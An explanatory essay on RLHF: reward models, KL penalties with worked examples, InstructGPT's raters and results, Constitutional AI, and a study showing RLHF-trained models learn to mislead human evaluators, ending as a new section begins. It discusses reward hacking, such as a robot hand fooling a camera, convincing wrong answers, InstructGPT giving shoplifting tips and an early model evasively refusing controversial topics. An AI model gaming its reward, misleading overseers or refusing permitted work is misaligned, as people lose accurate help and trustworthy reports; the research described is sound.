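# What RLHF aligns language models to, and what it cannot fix

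## How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers applied an early form to Atari games in 2017 and to language models from 2019, and the method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes modern training as a mixture of imitating good answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

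Preference training suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. Accuracy is different because an answer is right or wrong whatever a rater thinks of it. How much the training improves accuracy depends on the details of the procedure, and the mathematics is simple enough to work through with two answers and a calculator.

### From predicting text to answering questions

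A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given some text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program writes by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text.

Pretraining does not make a network answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and scraps of what look like web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but only Tülu 3 gave it in a form a person would want.

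Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the three-step version that became standard, in order to build OpenAI's InstructGPT:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains to imitate these demonstrations, still by predicting the next token.
2. People compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and a reward model trains to predict which answer they will prefer.
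3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Comparisons have two advantages over demonstrations, though training on demonstrations alone would be simpler. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one. A comparison also gives the model an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration does not.

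### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Call that number r. Raters never supply it. They only say "this one rather than that one", so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

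P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training then minimizes the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the scores are in the wrong order. If raters split over a pair of answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted split equals the actual one. The gap in reward is then the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so a 60–40 split gives a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

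### Optimizing against the score

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that simply maximizing the reward in the third step goes wrong even when the reward is perfect. The best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, so the model would lose all its variety and any sign of its uncertainty. When the reward is imperfect, models trained this way tend to drift into nonsense that scores well.

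Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than it was under the starting model. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes change, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small β lets training optimize the reward harder.

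In this report, β is always the penalty weight, but some papers define it the other way round. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), for instance, uses 1/β as the penalty weight, so a larger β means stronger optimization.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and Korbak and colleagues both derive. For each prompt,

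new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating. The starting model supplies the prior, the raters' approval plays the part of evidence, and β determines how heavily that evidence counts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this formula to express the gap in reward between two answers in terms of how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, DPO usually performs slightly worse than full reinforcement learning in head-to-head tests, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler. DPO aims at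 the same solution, so what follows applies to it too.

### Two answers and a 60–40 vote

Suppose a model answers a question confidently but wrongly 30% of the time, and correctly but with hedging 70% of the time. Raters comparing the two answers prefer the wrong one by 60 to 40, perhaps because it sounds more authoritative.

The gap in reward is ln 1.5. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 0.64, which raises its share from 30% to about 39%. At β = 0.2, the exponent is five times as large, so the multiplier is 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6. This has the same effect as counting one 60–40 vote as five independent votes with the same result.

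| β | Multiplier on the odds of the wrong answer | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

The penalty determines where training stops. Raising the wrong answer's probability from 30% to 76% increases the average reward by 0.19 and produces a KL divergence of 0.46. The penalty is β times that divergence, so the change lowers the training objective at β = 1 but raises it at β = 0.2, where the penalty is only 0.09.

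At β = 0.2 the model gives the wrong answer three times out of four, even though the raters were nearly evenly split. The same arithmetic can also make correct answers more common. If the raters had preferred the correct answer by 60 to 40, the wrong one would have fallen from 30% to 22% at β = 1 and to about 5% at β = 0.2. A model can improve a lot even if its raters are only modestly inclined to recognize good answers, which is a large part of why RLHF succeeded.

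### Truth enters only through the raters

The calculation uses only the starting probabilities, the votes and β, so no term in the objective refers to truth except through the raters' choices. If the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped and the votes stayed the same, training would proceed in exactly the same way. The penalty gives some indirect protection, since a base model that has read a lot of accurate text will tend to favor accurate answers, but it preserves the model's existing errors just as strongly. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

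Because training multiplies the probabilities of answers that the model can already produce, an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Training therefore cannot supply a fact the model never had. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of preference training as selecting desired behavior from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers. Preference training can shift the model's answers toward the correct belief because the model has already learned it.

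A language model gives almost no string of words a probability of exactly zero. Under the formula, an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance could rise to even odds against its rivals at β = 0.2 if raters preferred it about 98% of the time. Real training can't produce this shift, because raters compare only answers that models have written, and reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model has sampled. With tens of thousands of prompts, as InstructGPT had, a one-in-a-billion answer never comes up.

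How much the ratings change a model also depends on how undecided it was to begin with. With the same 60–40 vote and the same β = 0.2, a model that starts out giving the wrong answer only 1% of the time ends up giving it 7% of the time, not 76%. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that a slanted reward barely changes a base model that is already sure of its answer. What the model knew before anyone rated it therefore affects both what it can say and how easily ratings can stop it from saying it.

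The term "reweighting" can understate how much training changes a model's skills, as opposed to the facts it knows. Lambert uses "elicitation theory" for the idea that training after the base model only draws out existing potential, and thinks it will probably hold only for lighter training. Developers now spend far more computation on reinforcement learning than they did in 2022. Base models trained this way on mathematics learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then do better on other reasoning tests too. These gains are compatible with the formula because a long solution, unlike someone's date of birth, can be broken into steps. Each step can be fairly likely even when the whole solution is very unlikely, and repeated rounds of training can build up the habit of chaining the steps together.

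### Where the idealization fails

The exact solution is the best possible distribution over answers. Actual training adjusts the weights of one network using the answers it samples, and it may end up with a different distribution. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the chosen one. The worked example shows only the first kind of failure. For the second, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports small experiments with toy language models and a reward that only recorded whether an output was valid. With a weak KL penalty, nearly all outputs became valid, but the model concentrated on very few of them and moved away from the target distribution. This happened with all eight of the randomly generated base models. Real training can therefore produce an even more uneven distribution than the table suggests.

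Besides setting β, a developer can control how far a model moves by stopping training once the KL divergence reaches some limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty instead often makes little difference. The rows of the table are therefore best read as weaker and stronger optimization in general, whatever method a developer uses.

The "starting model" in the formula is the model already trained on demonstrations, not the raw base model, because Ouyang and colleagues measure the KL penalty from there. The 30% and 70% in the example also belong to that model. Demonstrations can in principle teach a model something new, since a person writes them, but a few thousand written answers are very little compared with the text used to train the base model.

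The largest simplification is probably the score itself. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a fixed worth, which raters perceive with some noise. Lambert lists ways in which people don't fit this model: their preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and are sometimes circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Comparisons also leave out how much a rater cares. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two types of answer. Type A is always worth 1 to the rater. Type B is worth 10, but the rater recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worthless. The rater values B at 4 on average but prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so training favors A.

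### Reward hacking

In the worked example, the average reward goes up as the model gets worse. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined it as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and getting poor results on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they show that this standard is nearly impossible to meet. Across all possible ways a model might behave, it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it stays the same whatever the model does.

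*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a threshold for "poor results" by defining reward hacking as occurring when the optimized model earns less true reward than the starting model. If accuracy is the true reward, the example counts as reward hacking at any β. At β = 0.2, accuracy drops from 70% to 24%.

Two gaps can produce this outcome. The reward model may mispredict the raters, for example by giving high scores to odd strings of rare tokens that no person would like. More and fresher comparisons can narrow that gap. Or the reward model may predict the raters perfectly while the raters approve of answers that aren't true, as in the example, where every score correctly forecast the vote. More votes from the same raters would only make the reward model's estimate of the 60–40 split more precise. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training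 examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. A model that hacks its reward also scores well on new examples, but the score doesn't quite measure the right thing.

### Four sources of error

Raters may lack the information they need to judge an output. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In another study they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Raters should make fewer errors of this type if they get better tools, more expertise or access to sources, at least until the material becomes too hard for any available person to judge.

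Raters who can tell which answer is right may still prefer one that sounds confident, runs longer, looks tidier or agrees with the user. As Lambert stresses, the reward model combines honesty with tone, format, length and taste in a single number, which also reflects the rater's culture and even the design of the rating screen. Optimization then acts on the whole mixture. In the case of agreeing with users, Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it, and they trace the bias to the raters' choices. Better-informed raters would not help much with this problem, but asking raters a different question might.

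Raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues report that in three well-known RLHF projects, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. A 60–40 split might mean that every rater wavers, or that six raters in ten firmly hold one view and the other four hold the opposite view just as firmly. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. Standard methods treat disagreement as noise, and hard optimization then produces outputs that mostly reflect the majority's preferences. This is harmless on questions of fact when the majority is right, but questions of taste, politics or manners may have no right answer for a larger sample to converge on. On those questions, the developer's choice of whom to hire as raters in effect determines whose preferences count.

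The last source is the model's own lack of knowledge, not the raters. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question, and it invents one 90% of the time and admits ignorance the other 10%. If the raters know the truth and prefer the admission by 60 to 40, preference training at β = 0.2 raises admissions from 10% to about 46%. That is a real improvement, but the missing answer has to come from somewhere else, such as more training text or a document the model can look up.

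## InstructGPT: a model trained on the judgments of forty contractors

The examples so far used hypothetical votes, but InstructGPT was trained on real ones from about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose the contractors, what it asked them to do and how often they disagreed. The researchers started from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020.

### Choosing and instructing the raters

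OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In a screening test, candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both with their own judgments. Candidates also replied to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates to list the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech, hoping to cover many groups. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice themselves.

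Nineteen raters answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. This record is less detailed than later datasets such as PRISM, which link ratings to the backgrounds of the people who gave them.

For each prompt, a rater saw four to nine answers. They gave each answer an overall score, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts yielded roughly ten times as many comparisons.

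While the raters were producing training data, including the data for the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". They had put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model when to refuse raised design problems that they left for later.

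Even in the evaluation, raters could rank a slightly less truthful answer higher if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

### One rater per comparison

Two raters who judged the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider this quite high for such a complex task. OpenAI's researchers had agreed equally often in an earlier project on summaries. But most comparisons had only one rater, because a second would have cost more.

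An average agreement rate doesn't show where people disagree. Leaving ties aside, raters would agree 73% of the time if every pair of answers split them about 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model can partly work out which kinds of question divide people, since it pools many similar comparisons, but it cannot learn which people hold which view. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that the average preference may be the wrong target anyway, for example when a text mainly affects a minority whose members see it differently.

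OpenAI's researchers checked whether the model had merely absorbed the quirks of its own raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters they hadn't been trained on, against 72.4% for those they had, which is close to how often a second rater would have agreed. A separate set of contractors, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. These contractors came from the same two vendors, so the check is only weak evidence about people who don't do this kind of work.

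### What improved

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, so the preference stage improved on imitation alone. Most of the test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave much the same result.

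Raters found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user has supplied. These tasks suit human feedback because the rater can check the answer against the source. Both figures may be too low, because people miss many errors when they check summaries.

The gain was smaller where raters had no source to check against. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions on which popular myths invite a false answer, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Human graders found a "small but significant" improvement over GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Automatic graders, which were trained language models, found a much larger improvement, judging 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers both true and informative,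 against 25% of GPT-3's. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

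At first, training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning removed most of these losses. This worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, which should in principle hold a model closer to its old abilities. When the researchers raised the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.02 to 2 on the smallest model, the losses remained and the reward dropped sharply.

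The default β of 0.02 is far below any value in the previous section's table. Under the exact formula, it would count each vote fifty times and turn a 60–40 preference into a near certainty. Real training, which used 256,000 sampled answers, presumably stopped well short of that. Raters gave their best scores to models with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor scores to those with a β of 2 or no penalty.

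### Less toxic when told to be polite

The main toxicity result was that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this depended heavily on telling the models to be respectful.

Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings for a model to complete, ranging from innocuous to foul. They drew 5,000 openings, spread evenly across that range, and presented them in three ways: with no instruction, with a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with a request to be as biased and offensive as possible. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the completions from 0 to 1. The average scores for the largest models were as follows.

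| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With the polite instruction, InstructGPT's average was about 16% below GPT-3's. Without any instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive text InstructGPT scored 40% higher. The polite instruction had almost no effect on GPT-3. Human ratings on 1,729 of the openings confirmed that InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 with the polite instruction but not without an instruction. Training had made the model much more responsive to instructions, including requests for offensive text, but had changed its behavior little when it was given no instruction.

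Human raters judged the model trained only on demonstrations to be the least toxic. They also liked its completions least and found them the least natural continuations of the prompt, perhaps because many were very short or garbled. A natural continuation of a toxic prompt is often toxic, so a preference for natural continuations can conflict with a preference for non-toxic ones.

InstructGPT was similarly obedient when asked how to steal from a grocery store. It gave tips, while GPT-3 responded with a string of unrelated questions. Ouyang and colleagues call the tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation, and they attribute the shoplifting answer to the priority on helpfulness in the training data. If so, the raters followed the researchers' instructions, and the model correctly learned to prioritize helpfulness.

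Bias did not improve either. The researchers took two sets of paired sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", or whether a hard worker is named Carl or Jerome, and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two sentences. They used entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On CrowS-Pairs, the set that varies names and groups, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.362 and InstructGPT only 0.243, about what a 96–4 split would give.

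InstructGPT scored as more biased when told to be respectful, but this measure counts any confident choice between sentences as bias, even a choice against a stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction made the models more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypical. The result is better read as a lack of improvement than as proof of harm. Neither test measures the hidden racial bias that later researchers found in how models respond to dialect.

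### Socks and a pumpkin

Two of the printed failures concern truth more directly. One prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 replied that eating socks means tasting the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of these theories. InstructGPT's answer is cautious about the reasons for eating socks but never questions the assumption that people should.

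Another prompt was about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would very likely explode. GPT-3's explanation was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, and ended with the possibility that the pumpkin might break, fall over or be obliterated.

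In both cases a sensible rater would choose InstructGPT's answer over GPT-3's. A comparison rewards the best available answer, even when all the answers are poor.

The researchers suggest a different cause for each failure, though they tested neither. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters may have favored hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned this preference. InstructGPT probably accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one. The evaluation instructions did cover such cases (if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer should say that she didn't), but a rule for raters can affect the model only through prompts to which the rule applies.

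If the explanation for the hedging is right, the raters were following an instruction that most people would endorse, and optimization carried it too far. The raters weren't ignorant or careless. An instruction to reward directness could just as easily have produced confident mistakes. (Whether preference training makes a model's confidence match its accuracy is a separate question, which OpenAI later measured on GPT-4.) By 2026 at least one developer, Anthropic, was pushing against hedging. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help.

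### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues ask this question in their discussion and name three groups whose preferences shaped the model. The raters chose between answers. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, which determined what the model practiced. Nearly half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, and about 15% asked a question. Ouyang and colleagues add that these customers do not represent everyone who uses language models or is affected by them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the group was skewed toward people the employees knew.

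The interests of these groups can conflict. A customer might want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The raters couldn't see where a prompt came from or what the answer was for, so they had to guess the user's intention. Ouyang and colleagues do not argue that these were the right people to ask. They think no single model can satisfy everyone, and suggest building models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

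The list understates the researchers' influence, because they also chose the raters partly for agreeing with them. This makes it unclear what purpose the raters' votes served, and whether a rater who disagreed with a researcher about an answer was mistaken.

### Extensions, evidence or authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the answer depends on which of three jobs the rater has, and that developers rarely say which.

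- **Extension.** Raters judge as the designers would if the designers had time to look at every case. A rater who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake, and the designers can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Raters tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational.
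- **Authority.** Raters have a right to help decide because of whom they represent, even if they know no more than the designers. Coyne doubts that a lone contractor could have such a right. He thinks a randomly chosen, representative group might, if the company agreed to be bound by it, and compares such a group to a small legislature.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension. The researchers screened for raters who agreed with them, graded the raters' writing and said outright that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Some features don't fit this classification, such as asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which makes sense only if candidates might notice things the researchers would miss. Yet the same screening test marked candidates down for flagging different text from the researchers, a kind of conflict Coyne calls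 self-defeat.

He also points to the instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which didn't specify whose idea of harm the raters should apply. He suggests that raters fill such gaps differently, and that this may partly explain why they often disagree. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in the earlier summarization project, where the researchers' own judgment was the standard, the researchers agreed with one another no more often than InstructGPT's raters did.

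The 73% agreement rate means something different under each of Coyne's models. If raters are extensions of the designers, disagreement is noise around the designers' view, and using one rater per comparison is a reasonable way to save effort. If raters are evidence about a fact, disagreement means somebody is wrong, and the remedy is to find people who know the subject or consult a source. If raters are evidence about a community's opinions, or an authority that represents the community, the disagreement is part of what the designers need to know, and they lose it by collecting only one rating per comparison.

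Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. He thinks designers can reasonably decide a model's tone themselves, but should treat raters' judgments of factual accuracy as evidence and choose those raters for their knowledge. He favors giving a representative group real authority over politically contested questions. This would cost more than collecting one combined rating, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne concedes this but replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, although it is hidden.

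One might object that designers usually want their model to be accurate, so extending their wishes is the same as gathering evidence. Coyne allows for this, saying that designers who want the truth should choose raters who can find it. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers would then help only on questions the researchers could answer correctly themselves.

### Written principles and hired experts

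Giving raters more freedom has problems too. According to Coyne, for its first RLHF assistant, also from 2022, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

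Bai and colleagues replaced the workers' judgments of harm with a language model's. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They told it to criticize each answer using a written principle, then rewrite it. In their example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi. After criticizing that answer, it warns that breaking in invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They trained a base model on the rewritten answers and had it produce pairs of new ones. A language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human votes on harm in training the reward model. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

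People still made all the helpfulness comparisons. Researchers chose the principles, about ten of them, in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they thought a wider group should redo them. Crowdworkers also judged the finished models, and at a given level of helpfulness they rated the new ones less harmful than those trained on human judgments of harm. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison reflects a new instruction as well as a new method.

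The clearest advantage is that anyone can read ten written principles and object to one, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of votes and say what they add up to. Bai and colleagues warn, however, that automating more of the supervision could make the decisions behind it harder to see. The model must still interpret each principle, and Coyne points out that its understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from its training text. He therefore regards the method as a mixture in which the principles extend the designers' views and the model supplies a sort of evidence about how people use words. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles instead.

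In January 2026 Anthropic expanded the idea, replacing its list of principles with the long document by Askell and colleagues, which gives reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic says that Claude models use the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that it can then train later models on both. The company consulted outside experts while drafting the document, but it sets out Anthropic's own intentions and takes precedence over the company's other guidance. In Coyne's terms this is largely extension again, with a model doing most of the work that contractors did for InstructGPT.

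Developers also still pay people, now often experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, which supply AI companies with lawyers, doctors and engineers to teach and grade models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains the demand. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write detailed criteria for good work.

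The article follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long checklists of what made those answers ideal. Nobody on that project told her whose model she was training or what the work was for, whereas InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. On her next project she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, which is close to what InstructGPT's raters did.

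All of these methods depend on someone's judgment. A constitution moves much of it from the raters to the people who write the principles and the model that applies them. The principles can require honesty, but an AI judge can reward a true answer only if it can recognize one. Experts help more on questions of fact. A lawyer may spot an invented precedent that a generalist would miss, and a checklist can apply that knowledge to cases the lawyer never sees. On questions of taste or politics, the lawyer has no such advantage, and the company still has to decide whose view to use.

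## A disputed experiment: does training on approval produce convincing errors?

InstructGPT's evaluators preferred its answers, but people can only mark down the errors they notice. If training rewards answers that look right, the errors that remain may be the ones people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by hiring people to judge answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people believed them more often. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, and a re-examination presented there a year later traced much of the result to faults in the training setup.

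### Correctness, judgment and proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. Correctness is what developers want, such as a working program. Human judgment is what they can collect, usually one person's opinion formed in limited time. The proxy is the automatic score that training optimizes, which in standard RLHF comes from the reward model.

Some reward hacking is obvious to any developer who reads a few outputs. Wen and colleagues were looking for a kind that misleads people, including the developers who check the model's work, by exploiting human weaknesses such as a tendency to trust answers that cite statistics. They call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended, to distinguish it from deception that somebody prompted or trained a model to produce.

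### Two tasks and forty-five evaluators

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five readers with no time limit had established which was correct. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and trained it to imitate written answers and arguments. They then ran reinforcement learning against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

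The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The researchers had too few human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, so they built a proxy based on how people checked programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy gave a reward whenever a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). Full correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

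Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had dropped candidates from both groups who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the full passage on screen. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about fifteen minutes, so evaluators of the reading answers had time to search the passage but do little more.

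Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and none saw the same question twice.

### More approval without more accuracy

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved in any. An evaluator counted as approving an output if they were more than 50% confident it was correct.

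| Task and proxy | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They were not very reliable before reinforcement learning either, when they misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers.

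The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programming), so a few gullible people could not have produced these averages. People did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy then improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the proxies. The researchers took this as a sign that their training code worked and that the imperfect proxies caused the problem. But this check did not use the reward models, so it could not show whether those models had enough information.

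### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

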